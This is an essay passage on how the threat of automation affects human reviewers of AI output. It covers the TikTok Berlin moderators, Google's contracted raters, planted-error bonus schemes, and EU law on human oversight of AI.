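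The colleague may also stop taking the flags seriously, since only 19 percent of the more suspicious reviewer's flags point to real errors, compared with about 30 percent of the baseline reviewer's. If the colleague used to act on every real error flagged but now dismisses more than one in nine of them as false alarms, fewer than 40 of the 45 errors will get fixed. The extra flags will then have made the final result less accurate as well as slower to produce.

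Needless rejections do more lasting damage when they become training data. In the Upwork experiment, making reliance visible raised the number of wrong labels from about 209 per 1,000 to 236, so a model trained on those labels would learn from 13 percent more mistakes. Training only on flagged outputs would be riskier still, because 81 percent of the outputs flagged by the more suspicious reviewer in the example would be correct.

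Extra skepticism is useful when errors are common, when a missed error does great harm, or when a second look takes little effort. A needless call to a pharmacist is a small burden compared with a wrong dose. Skepticism can also correct for too much trust in the AI, as with the physicians who sent at least a third of the faulty drafts to patients unedited. Even the low-skill reviewers in the illustration of Weitzner's model catch 66 errors they would otherwise miss, though they also needlessly reject 177 correct outputs. The employer would gain from their showing off if a missed error did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output.

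These calculations assume that reviewers flag the outputs they find most suspicious. If they choose their extra flags at random, as the workers in Almog's Upwork experiment might as well have done, they raise many more needless flags for each additional error they catch. For the bored or resentful reviewer described earlier, the number rises from 19 to about 86.

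## Content moderators, AI raters and engineers facing automation

In July 2025, moderators at TikTok's Berlin office went on strike because, according to their union, the company was about to hand their work to AI and outside contractors. That summer, more than 200 people who rated answers from Google's AI products lost their jobs, and some feared that they had trained their own replacements. Experiments can only imitate the threat these reviewers faced. But most of what we know about them comes from companies, unions and workers who were arguing about jobs and pay and had no need to count the errors reviewers missed.

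### TikTok's moderators in Berlin

TikTok planned to cut about 165 of its roughly 400 jobs in Berlin, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that records large job cuts. Of these, 150 were in Trust and Safety, the department that moderates content, and 15 were in TikTok Live. News reports give totals between 150 and 160.

The union, ver.di, said that AI models and external contractors would do the work instead. But *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs* (Desmarais) reports that TikTok said it wanted to bring the team together "into fewer locations to streamline workflows and improve efficiency". TikTok was more open about AI in Britain, where it put more than 400 London jobs at risk. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that TikTok policy director Ali Law told MPs that AI, third parties and specialist teams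 would make moderation faster and more effective.

The Berlin moderators therefore risked losing their jobs to both AI and contractors, but only the threat from AI gave them a reason to hope that the AI would fail. Neither the union's figures nor the company's separate the jobs lost to AI from those lost to contractors.

The strikers' slogan was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!", the European Federation of Journalists reports in *Germany*. According to heise online's *Berlin*, ver.di said that the moderators had trained the AI themselves. This is plausible, because a platform can use each decision to remove or keep a video as a training example. Ver.di also said that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, trained the models. Both statements can be true, since engineers can build a model from examples that moderators supply. It is unclear how much the AI learned from the Berlin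 team.

Even if the claim is right, it isn't evidence that anyone reviewed badly. Moderators who labeled videos before they knew about the plan couldn't have spoiled or withheld those labels in response to it. The slogan was a demand for payment for work they had already done.

In a dispute that lasted months, TikTok workers in Germany held five one-day strikes, then began a four-day strike on September 23. They wanted severance pay worth three years' salary and 12 months' extra notice, but TikTok refused to negotiate with their union, ver.di. Instead, the company went to the labor court to establish a legal basis for dismissing people without the union's agreement. The court set up a "settlement body", according to ZNetwork's *Workers at Germany's TikTok Go on Strike*.

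The workers got far less than they had asked for. Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set* reports that an arbitration committee approved payments of at least €17,000 per person, rising with length of service. Workers would get €3,000 more for each child, €5,000 more for a disability, and a bonus for agreeing not to sue. TikTok sent dismissal letters, and ver.di ended the dispute without a collective agreement.

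The two sides were far apart. Under the German rule that Desmarais describes, half a month's pay for each year of service, a hypothetical moderator who earned €3,000 a month and had worked there for four years would get €6,000. Under the union's demand, the same moderator would have got €108,000.

Between the announcement and the settlement, the Berlin moderators didn't know how much severance pay they would get, so it gave them less reason to stay careful. But some had another strong reason to avoid being fired. Ver.di said many were not German citizens and could lose their right to stay in the country along with their jobs. The settlement gave some of these workers a limited extension of their notice.

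The work was also fast. In *Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant*, the journalists Zimmermann and Davies (2025) report a moderator's account of checking 800 to 1,000 videos a day. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that leaves 29 to 36 seconds per video, and many TikTok videos are longer. A moderator at this pace would have to skip parts of some videos, however motivated they were. The same moderator took pride in the job, which fits the earlier point that satisfaction in careful work can motivate people when pay and job security do not.

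### The raters behind Google's AI products

Google pays other companies to supply the raters who score, rewrite and test answers from its AI products, such as the chatbot Gemini and the AI Overviews shown with search results. One is GlobalLogic, owned by Hitachi. It had long supplied "generalist raters" for Google's search engine and added a group of "super raters" for AI products in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

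The magazine Wired first reported the layoffs, and several other outlets have described its findings. Goreja (2025) writes that more than 200 contract workers, most of them at GlobalLogic, lost their jobs without warning. One recalled being "just cut off".

Automation is one possible reason for the layoffs. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that Wired saw internal documents suggesting GlobalLogic was developing an AI that could do the rating work. But this doesn't show that the AI had already replaced the people who left. Many workers blamed the layoffs on their own complaints about pay, job security and working conditions. Employees also alleged that GlobalLogic regularly cut staff while hiring new people, which would mean that at least some raters were replaced by other raters.

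Because job insecurity is a perception, the raters' beliefs matter more for reviewers' motivation than which explanation was right. But different beliefs could lead to different behavior, since keeping quiet and doing their normal work can protect raters who think the company punishes complaints, but not those who think an AI will take over whatever they do.

Super raters whom GlobalLogic hired directly reportedly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22. The midpoints of these ranges differ by $10 an hour, or about $20,000 over a full-time year.

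This pay gap alone could make the lower-paid raters less careful, even if nobody had mentioned automation. They would lose less by being fired for skimming, and they might resent colleagues who earned more for similar work. If an audit found that subcontracted raters missed more errors, it would therefore be hard to tell whether low pay, resentment or fear of being replaced by the AI was responsible.

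One generalist rater, Alex, complained of getting more demanding projects without a meaningful raise. Alex also compared raters to "lifeguards on the beach" who make sure nothing bad happens. People who see their work this way may keep doing it well even when they are unhappy with their employer, but a rater who had stopped reading carefully would probably not admit it to a journalist.

### Journalists who train AI models

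In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, four freelance journalists describe their work for AI companies. Two of them, Khaleda Khan and Darius Osborne, worked for companies that build leading models, and both had wondered whether they were training their own replacements.

Khan spent six months at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Khan corrected transcriptions, checked how Grok had arrived at its answers, and corrected it when it made up facts about subjects such as politics and crime. Khan remembers thinking, "Am I helping make something that will replace me?" xAI then chose not to renew Khan's contract, and Khan went back to freelancing in competition with AI.

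Osborne checks AI-generated videos at Meta for visual errors and inappropriate content. Osborne often thinks about training a replacement, but the work has made that threat seem more distant by showing how much human labor the AI still needs.

These two cases suggest that reviewing an AI can change how threatening it looks. A reviewer who spends all day finding its mistakes may conclude that it is a long way from taking their job. This would weaken replacement threat most among the reviewers who find the most errors. The reassurance should fade as the AI improves and errors become rarer.

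The journalists' situation also differs from the Berlin moderators' because the AI threatened the career they wanted, while the reviewing job paid their bills. Khan and Osborne both earned more from reviewing than from journalism, so they had a reason to do it well even if they disliked where it was leading. A rater who is fired for careless work loses that income immediately.

The other two journalists earned less from AI work than from journalism. In India, Bisma Farooq labeled data and flagged incorrect language for Invisible Technologies, which paid per completed task. Farooq found the work uncreative and the competition for tasks exhausting, and eventually quit.

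Paying people by the task can encourage them to skim even if they don't fear being replaced. Suppose a task pays 50 cents and takes three minutes to do carefully or two minutes to do carelessly. A careful rater earns $10 an hour and a careless one $15, as long as the company doesn't reject the careless work. A rater who expects the tasks to run out soon has even less reason to protect a good record.

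Bettina Blass, a freelancer in Germany since 2003, had noticed a decline in writing assignments and put it down to AI, but still spent a year and a half teaching a startup's editing tool how to turn press releases into news articles. The work included writing down conventions that journalists take for granted. Blass thinks journalists do better to learn about AI than to fight it.

The four interviews show that people can fear an AI, or blame it for lost work, and still help to improve it. They can't show how common this is, because journalists who refuse on principle to train AI would not have had such jobs to talk about. The interviews also don't measure how many errors Khan, Osborne and Farooq missed.

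### Who is left to review

Automation can also make reviewing worse by changing who does it. In a hypothetical team of ten, five reviewers catch 80 percent of errors and five catch 60 percent, so the team catches 70 percent. An announcement about automation leads three of the better reviewers to find other jobs, and the company replaces them with people who catch 60 percent. The team now catches 64 percent of errors, although nobody on it has become less careful.

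A researcher who compared the team before and after the announcement might blame the whole decline on fear or resentment. To separate the causes, the researcher would have to follow the same people over time, as Strunk and colleagues did with teachers.

The best reviewers may have the best offers elsewhere, but they may also have the most reason to think the company will keep them, so they won't always be the first to leave. Turnover could improve the team if the employer can tell which reviewers are weakest and moves them out first.

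*'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, describes how organizations can lose experienced reviewers. The article draws on a panel discussion with people from industry and on conversations with organizations. Tate and Yang write that experts with unrealistic workloads suffered from burnout and often left. Their replacements may be more junior people who are readier to trust AI-generated work and sign it off quickly.

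Less knowledge would lower these junior reviewers' sensitivity, and more trust in the AI would raise their threshold for objecting. Both changes reduce the hit rate. Tate and Yang don't report error counts, so this explanation is plausible but unmeasured.

Tate and Yang say that whoever created a report or prototype used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer about 20 percent, but that AI has reversed these shares. The reversal adds to reviewers' workload only when the number of reports grows. If a report once took eight hours to write and two to review, and now takes half an hour to write and two hours to review, the reviewer's share has risen from 20 to 80 percent with no extra work per report. But the writer can now produce 16 reports in the time that one used to take, and reviewing all of them would take 32 hours. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

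A senior manager at a large multinational told Tate and Yang that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months and needed to find out how AI tools could make this possible. If the amount of code stayed the same, each remaining engineer would be responsible for four times as much of it. Much of that work would be reviewing, since AI would write more of the code.

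An engineer on this team who expects the company to keep the best performers has a strong reason to impress it. One place for every four people is close enough to an even contest for extra effort to matter, by the reasoning in Banerjee and Singh's model. But an ambitious engineer might use AI to write more code and spend less time reading what colleagues' AI tools have written, because managers can see finished features more easily than bugs that a reviewer kept out of the product. Duma and colleagues found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, which suggests that careful reading is already easy to skip.

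Engineers who expect to lose their jobs regardless have different incentives, and the company needs them to share what they know about the code. They may know why an odd-looking piece of code exists and what breaks if an AI tidies it up. Once they leave, the remaining reviewers can't fully replace that knowledge, however hard they work.

High turnover can also make the threat of automation matter less. Zimmermann and Davies report that people tended to leave the Berlin moderation team after three or four years. A moderator who expects to leave in about three and a half years already has less to lose than someone who expects to stay for ten. With the same numbers as before in the no-shirking condition, the required wage above rV is about 1.17e for this moderator and 1.075e for the person who expects to stay ten years. If the company announces that the job will probably last another year, both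 figures rise to 1.525e, so the increase is slightly smaller for the moderator who already expected to leave sooner.

### Do insecure reviewers speak up?

Besides approving or rejecting individual outputs, reviewers may notice that an AI keeps inventing legal cases, or that the instructions make them approve answers that are clearly wrong. A reviewer who is afraid of losing the job might mark down each bad answer but avoid telling a manager about the pattern.

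GlobalLogic's raters had some reason to think that speaking up was risky. In Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges* (2025), a team lead named Levario describes sending colleagues an Alphabet Workers Union survey about their pay, benefits and working conditions. GlobalLogic then introduced a new policy on "social spaces". A February 2025 complaint alleged that raters were illegally silenced over pay. Levario said that workers who push for better conditions get "intimidated or fired". The layoffs a few months later would have made speaking up seem riskier, whether or not they were related to the complaints.

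TikTok dismissed a union representative in Berlin shortly after the first strikes. The European Federation of Journalists called the dismissal retaliation, and an official of the union ver.di said it was meant to intimidate other employees.

These conflicts were all about pay and working conditions, and a rater who is afraid to discuss wages may still feel free to report a fault in the model. But the report often has to go to the same managers. A subcontracted rater can be two companies away from the people who build the AI, and may also doubt that a warning would reach anyone able to act on it.

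The Berlin moderators, in contrast, became more outspoken when their jobs were at risk. The works council said that TikTok's AI repeatedly marked posts with rainbow flags as "controversial" or hate speech, and removed them or showed them to almost no one. Ver.di warned that without moderators who understood the political and cultural context, the platform was more likely to help manipulative campaigns.

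The groups may have differed partly because the raters still had more to lose. Raters who hope to keep their jobs have a much stronger reason to avoid annoying their employer than moderators whose department is about to close. The Berlin moderators also had a union to speak for them. If this explanation is right, a company will hear least from reviewers while it is still deciding whom to keep, but two workplaces in different countries are not enough to establish that pattern.

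Managers may also disbelieve reviewers who speak out, because the reviewers' warnings about the AI are arguments for keeping their own jobs. The examples about rainbow flags could be accurate and still be weak evidence of how often the AI made mistakes, because the works council had a strong incentive to choose striking cases. A company has to check a representative sample itself to find out whether its reviewers are right.

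### Did moderation get worse?

TikTok publishes a lot of data about its moderation, including data from before and after the Berlin cuts. Most of it covers posts that TikTok removed, so it doesn't measure missed errors, which are the harmful posts that TikTok left up.

TikTok's main quality measure in Europe is an accuracy rate. The company's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports a rate of 99.12 percent for the second half of 2024 and 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025, when TikTok removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. For the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reports that 97.6 percent of automated decisions were correct.

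TikTok's error rate appears to have tripled, from 0.8 to 2.4 percent, in the half-year when the Berlin moderators were on strike, but the earlier figures cover its moderation systems generally and the later one covers only automated decisions. TikTok also included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and short comments may be harder for software to judge than videos.

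Even comparable figures would leave out the violations a platform missed if they measured only whether its removals were correct. Suppose 1,000 videos break the rules. If a platform removes 500 of them and five harmless videos, about 99 percent of its removals are correct. If it later removes only 100 of them and one harmless video, about 99 percent of its removals are still correct, but the share of rule-breaking videos it removes has fallen from 50 to 10 percent.

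Accuracy targets for individual moderators can be misleading in a different way. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, an 85 percent target would penalize the reviewer who flagged more readily and missed only 5 errors, while the reviewer with the higher threshold, who missed 20, would score best of all. Moderators who fear for their jobs and know the company ranks them by accuracy would therefore be sensible to remove less, even without being told to.

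British MPs asked TikTok for evidence that replacing moderators would not harm users. Law replied for TikTok in November 2025 that the company's own analysis showed AI would have a "positive impact on user safety". The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that TikTok had not shared the data or the risk assessment behind this claim. TikTok responded that it already published statistics every quarter.

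In a letter to the same committee the following April, TikTok (2026) compared the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter a year earlier. The figures are global, and the last three rows appear to refer only to misinformation.

| | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
| Removed videos as a share of all published | 0.7% | 0.5% |
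| Videos removed for misinformation | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Removed before anyone reported them | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone watched them | 80.1% | 93% |

TikTok clearly became faster at removing the misinformation it found, which benefits users because a false video that nobody watches does no harm. But these percentages leave out the videos TikTok never found. Suppose a platform removes 90 out of 100 false videos, 72 of them (80 percent) before anyone watches them. A year later it removes 60 out of 100, 56 of them (93 percent) before anyone watches them. The percentage has improved, but the number of false videos still online has risen from 10 to 40.

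The share of published videos that TikTok removed fell from 0.7 to 0.5 percent. Either people posted a smaller proportion of harmful videos, or TikTok missed more of them, or it changed what it counted as harmful. Removals grew by 15 percent, which together with the two percentages implies that the number of published videos grew by roughly 60 percent, although rounding makes this uncertain. TikTok points out that removals can rise or fall for many reasons, such as new tools or an election.

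A change in moderators' work would barely affect statistics for the whole platform. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8 percent of violating content in Europe without human review. If people handled the other 6.2 percent and their accuracy fell by ten percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.6 points. The Berlin team handled only a fraction of the content that people reviewed, so a drop in its accuracy alone would have an even smaller effect.

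Independent reviewers have looked at some of the content that TikTok left up. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can ask Appeals Centre Europe to decide whether a social media platform followed its own rules, although the platform doesn't have to accept the decision. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026.

That year, the centre examined 291 posts that TikTok had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. It found that TikTok should have removed 242 of them, or 83 percent. The figure was 74 percent for Instagram, 61 percent for Facebook and 58 percent for YouTube. In disputes over other content TikTok had left up, the centre disagreed with the company 41 percent of the time.

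These 242 posts are the nearest thing to a count of missed errors, but we can't calculate a hit rate from them. Users and campaign groups chose to dispute these posts because they thought the posts broke the rules. We would also need to know how much hate speech TikTok removed correctly, since it could have a high hit rate and still leave up 242 posts.

The errors may not have been the moderators' either. The Slovak group digiQ sent the centre many posts that attacked minorities such as Roma people, and the centre disagreed with the platforms in 84 percent of the cases it examined. Most of these posts were in Slovak and had either got past the platforms' automated filters or not been assessed at all, so moderators may never have seen them, in which case their motivation made no difference.

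The figures also cannot show whether the Berlin cuts changed anything, because they cover the whole EU and combine a year's disputes, from before the first strike until long after it. Platforms not involved in the Berlin labour dispute also left up a lot of hate speech.

TikTok could use its own records, if it has kept them, to test whether the threat to its Berlin moderators' jobs affected their decisions. Experts could review a random sample of the videos that the moderators approved before and after they heard about the plan, without knowing when each decision was made. They could do the same for a moderation team elsewhere whose jobs were safe. The comparison would have to track individual moderators, because some probably left early, and account for any change in the videos that the AI sent them. If the Berlin moderators who stayed began to approve more harmful videos while those elsewhere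 did not, the threat to their jobs would be a likely cause.

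## Planted errors, pay and job protection as remedies

An employer can learn that its reviewers became less careful by checking old decisions, but only after the missed errors have gone out. To prevent the decline, it can pay directly for careful reading or change what reviewers expect to happen to their jobs. A bonus can motivate even someone whose job is about to end, but it does much less to reduce resentment or stop reviewers from withholding knowledge. Those problems depend more on how the employer treats reviewers and what it does with their corrections.

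### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in a random share ρ of the outputs that reviewers check. The employer knows the right answer in each case, and a reviewer who corrects a planted error earns a bonus b. Correcting one of the AI's own errors earns nothing extra, but reviewers can't tell the two apart, so they have to look for both.

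In the simple case used earlier, the hit rate equals effort, q(e) = e, and effort costs c(e) = ½e². A risk-neutral reviewer's expected bonus, minus the cost of effort, is

ρbe − ½e²

More effort raises the expected bonus at the rate ρb and the reviewer's disutility at the rate e, so the reviewer chooses e = ρb. The AI's own error rate, p, doesn't appear in this result, so the scheme avoids incentive collapse.

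If ρ is 0.05 and b is 10, effort is 0.5. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 contain planted errors. The reviewer catches 25 of them and earns 250, or 0.25 per output. The table compares this scheme with paying for each correct output.

| AI error rate (p) | Average accuracy pay per output for e = 0.5 | Average bonus per output for e = 0.5 | Real errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Bonus paid per real error caught |
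|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 47.5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 49.75 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 53 |
| 0.001 | 499.75 | 0.25 | about 0.5 | 526 |

With planted errors, an employer pays the same for a reviewer's attention however good the AI is. But the cost of catching each real error still rises as the AI improves, because there are fewer to find. An employer might reasonably decide that catching a real error isn't worth 526, and stop checking.

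The scheme suits reviewers who expect to be replaced, because the bonus doesn't depend on how long the job will last. Someone with three weeks left earns as much for finding a planted error as someone with ten years left, provided the company pays promptly. Worry can still reduce effort. If anxiety about rent makes reading twice as tiring for a reviewer, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the employer has to double the bonus to restore it.

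Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in computer simulations, where simulated people corrected an AI's labels to help estimate an average or a statistical relationship precisely. They used survey data on whether Americans approved of messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election, and data on protein structure. Their method cost about 80 percent less than the alternatives for the same precision on the survey data, and about 70 percent less on the protein data.

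The scheme also did better than the alternatives when the simulated workers put in only 25 to 75 percent of the expected effort. But in every version, the workers responded to the bonus because the researchers had programmed them to. The savings show what the scheme would be worth if real reviewers behaved in roughly the same way, and it would take a trial with people to find out whether they do.

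### How the scheme can go wrong

Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted errors. Suppose a reviewer can spot 40 of the 50 at a glance. Only 10 of the remaining 960 outputs contain a planted error, so the chance of a bonus on any one of them is about 1 percent, and the reviewer's effort on them falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. The reviewer catches 41 planted errors, or 82 percent, but only about 10 percent of the real ones. The employer would see the score rise from 50 to 82 percent and conclude that checking had improved.

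Yin and colleagues suggest making planted errors harder to recognize by reusing real AI mistakes that people later corrected. These look natural, but they leave out any kind of error that reviewers have always overlooked. A very reliable AI also makes few mistakes to reuse, and an older model's mistakes may differ from the current model's.

The employer can instead alter correct outputs, which is easier to do in large numbers, but the changes have to be the right size. A careful reviewer may reasonably accept a figure that is off by a tiny amount, while one that is off by a factor of ten can be caught without close reading. Results from experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos suggest that an employer could nearly double its reviewers' apparent hit rate just by planting bigger mistakes.

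Yin and colleagues argue that an unnatural planted error can still work if finding it takes as much reading as finding a real one. That is plausible for proofreading, where a reviewer has to read the whole text anyway, but less so for a doctor checking an AI's draft reply, who could catch a wrong dose without considering whether the AI had misunderstood the patient's question.

Another problem is that the model excludes false alarms, in which a reviewer changes a correct answer. If there are only two possible answers, as in the survey data, a reviewer could reverse every AI answer and collect every bonus without reading anything. With the numbers above, that would earn 0.5 per output, while honest work earns 0.25 and takes effort equivalent to 0.125. An employer would soon notice someone who reversed everything, but reviewers would still gain by reversing a few extra answers at random.

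The employer can prevent this by also rewarding reviewers for leaving known correct outputs alone. If these make up another 5 percent of the queue and reviewers earn 8 for each one they leave alone, honest work becomes the best choice again. The total bonus rises to about 0.65 per output, still far less than accuracy pay would cost at an error rate of 1 percent. The employer can also use known correct outputs to measure each reviewer's false-alarm rate, which makes it harder for reviewers to look useful by overruling the AI without good reason.

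The bonus also doesn't reward reviewers for finding new kinds of error. A reviewer who notices that the AI has begun to invent legal cases earns nothing for reporting it, because nobody planted that error. The employer could pay separately for these reports, but it would have to judge each one.

Finally, scores based on only a few dozen planted errors are unreliable. A reviewer who catches half of all planted errors in the long run will usually score between 36 and 64 percent on a batch of 50. If an employer used one batch to decide whom to replace first, the choice would depend mostly on luck. Any employer that plants errors also has to remove the ones reviewers miss, or patients and customers will receive deliberately wrong answers.

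### Checking raters when there is no right answer

Planted errors are little help when raters choose the better of two chatbot replies, because careful people often disagree about which reply is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites research that found more than a fifth of the labels unreliable in many datasets of this kind. The quality of the finished model also does little to show who was careless, because the company trains it on many people's choices at once.

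Employers usually check raters by having an expert rate some of the same pairs of replies. Suppose 70 percent of careful people prefer one reply and 30 percent prefer the other. A careful rater will then agree with a careful expert 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a rater who chooses at random will agree with the expert 50 percent of the time. The employer would need about 240 expert checks to have an 80 percent chance of telling the two raters apart.

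The consistency checks proposed in *How Humans Help LLMs* can need far fewer answers. If a careful rater gives the same answer nine times out of ten when a pair comes up again, the employer needs only about eight repeated pairs for the same 80 percent chance. But these checks miss raters who follow a lazy rule or deliberately choose the worse reply every time, so a company that fears sabotage by angry raters would still need experts.

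The paper also compares two ways of basing pay on these checks. A company can pay a bonus to everyone who reaches a pass mark, or it can make pay rise steadily with the score. Both fall short of paying for quality the company could observe perfectly, but the shortfall shrinks faster with steadily rising pay as the company checks more answers. Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall by about three-quarters with steadily rising pay and by a little more than half with the pass mark. This is a mathematical result that assumes raters can vary their care by degrees. The pass mark did better in earlier research that assumed people choose among a few fixed levels of effort.

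### Terms for a job that is ending

Bonuses for caught errors don't give reviewers a reason to stay until the work is finished, nor do they make up for the threat of dismissal weakening as the last day approaches. The no-shirking condition can help identify incentives that would do both.

In the earlier example, a reviewer would gain by skimming unless being caught cost them at least $5,000. No ordinary wage can keep the loss that large right up to a known closing date, but a completion bonus of about $5,000 can, if a reviewer caught skimming forfeits it.

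If the company audits less, so that catching someone takes a year instead of six months, the bonus has to double to $10,000. It also has to compete with outside offers, or the best reviewers may leave early. A bonus paid to everyone who stays, however badly they work, encourages people to turn up but not to read carefully.

Severance pay works the same way if people dismissed for carelessness lose it. TikTok's moderators in Berlin asked for three years' salary, far more than the $5,000 needed in the model. But their union wanted fair compensation for lost jobs, while the $5,000 is only the amount needed to deter skimming. A modest payment could remove the financial incentive to skim and still leave people angry enough to work badly.

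A record of planted errors that reviewers or their union can inspect would make it harder for an employer to avoid these payments by falsely accusing reviewers of skimming. The record would have to cover several batches to be fair.

An employer can also guarantee that nobody will lose their job to the AI for, say, two years. This should reduce worry and give people time to plan. But without a completion bonus, reviewers will have less incentive to be careful as the end of the guarantee gets closer. The twelve months' extra notice that the Berlin moderators demanded would have had the same limitation.

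Evidence from other workplaces suggests that advance notice matters, but doesn't isolate its effect. The Swedish factory workers had more notice than the German bakery staff, but they also had more freedom to reorganize their work. Sales fell much less at the bakery shops that the company sold, which suggests that continued contracts help, but the teams at those shops also stayed together.

Redeployment, a promise of another job in the company, gives reviewers something to lose and removes a reason to want the AI to fail. A similar promise eased tensions with the IT staff at Chase-Pitkin. But at the bakeries, sales collapsed even though the company offered other jobs to most staff of the closing shops. People may not have trusted the offers, or may have cared more about losing their colleagues.

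These tests are all indirect, and none measured careful checking. The case for the completion bonus rests on a model with made-up numbers. An employer already planning to automate several teams could learn more by offering different terms to randomly chosen teams and comparing how many known errors they catch.

### Keeping corrections out of the replacement

Under all of these terms, reviewers still have an incentive to withhold knowledge when their corrections train the system that will replace them. The employer could promise to use the corrections only to fix the outputs being corrected. A specialist would still expect to lose the job eventually, but good work would no longer speed up replacement. In the earlier no-shirking example, where careful reading is as burdensome as losing $10,000 a year, this promise would lower the wage needed for careful work by about $4,300 a year.

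To keep the promise, the employer has to give up corrections that could improve the AI. Reviewers would also need a way to check how the company uses its records, such as an outside audit, because a breach would be hard to undo.

It also complicates the planted-error scheme, since the most natural errors to plant are past mistakes that reviewers corrected. The company would have to store corrections for testing while keeping them from the engineers who train the next model. AI raters' corrections usually can't be kept out of training, because the raters' whole job is to produce training data. A company could instead pay them for the lost future work. If each correction costs the raters as a group $1 in earnings, as in the earlier example, paying them $1 per correction would compensate them.

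### What EU law requires

Two European laws set requirements for the people who oversee automated systems. The AI Act covers oversight of high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Platform Work Directive applies to companies that organize work through apps, such as food delivery services, and covers the software they use to manage their workers.

The AI Act's main articles on human oversight, Articles 14 and 26, don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both when it took effect on July 27, less than a week before the August 2026 deadline that many companies had been preparing for. The articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes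 significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030.

Article 14 is mainly about design, requiring companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are running, according to Agent Liability EU, a website about AI liability. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* adds that Article 14 also requires at least two competent, trained and authorized people to confirm a system's identification of someone before anyone acts on it. Two people who each independently catch 60 percent of wrong identifications would together catch 84 percent, but the second person adds very little if each relies on the other to check carefully.

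Under the 2026 amendment, the European Commission can limit Article 14 for some products if other EU safety rules protect people at least as well. That power doesn't extend to Article 26, which covers companies that use high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these companies to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Hallsworth complains that the Act ignores whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the work. This complaint goes too far on skills, which the competence and training requirements clearly cover. But Article 26 doesn't mention motivation or job security, and it leaves companies free to organize their own resources. A company could apparently comply while telling its overseers that AI will replace them within a year.

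Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. This rule helps an employee whose shifts the software will assign, but it doesn't require the employer to tell reviewers that the system they are checking may replace them.

Article 26 doesn't define "necessary support", so much depends on how the term is interpreted. Hallsworth suggests limiting the number of AI systems one person supervises, setting aside working time without AI oversight, and having people practice the tasks that the AI has taken over. These ideas address exhaustion and lost skill more than fear of replacement. Some companies may do much less. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organizational chart and assume this satisfies the rule.

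Article 10 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated decisions. Those people must have the authority to override the decisions and "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they do this work.

| | AI Act, Article 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
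|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People who oversee high-risk AI systems | People who oversee the software that manages platform workers |
| Competence and training | Required | Required |
| Authority | Required | Required, including power to override decisions |
| Support | "Necessary support" | Enough staff for effective oversight |
| Job security | Not mentioned | Protection from dismissal for doing the job |
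| When it applies | December 2027 or August 2028 | National laws due by December 2, 2026 |

The protection from dismissal is most useful to an overseer who is afraid to disagree with the software. Someone who reinstates a courier after the system recommended suspension should not lose their job for it. But the wording seems aimed at punishment, not redundancy. A platform that lays off half its overseers because a new system needs less supervision could argue that it isn't punishing anyone. The duty to employ enough people limits how many it can lay off, but doesn't protect any particular person's job.

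Most overseers can't yet rely on even this much, because all but four member states missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws by December 1 (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by the countries listed with Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

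Neither law was written for content moderators or AI raters. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary content moderation or scoring a chatbot's answers, and video moderators don't oversee software that manages couriers. Some raters in the EU may still benefit from the directive as platform workers, because it covers online tasks as well as deliveries. If software assigns their tasks and evaluates them, only a human may decide to close their accounts, and the platform must give written reasons. Raters hired through a subcontractor must get the same protection as those hired directly.

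If such a platform used planted errors, the directive would also require it to tell raters that software was evaluating them, what the software measured and why. This suits the scheme, since the bonus can only influence raters who know about the planted errors. The directive doesn't appear to require the platform to reveal which tasks contain them.

### Insuring a company's human reviewers

The remedies so far depend on someone wanting to keep capable reviewers. A company might not want to if its clients can't tell whether anyone competent checked the AI's work. For example, a radiology practice can deliver fluent reports whether it has excellent human reviewers or none.

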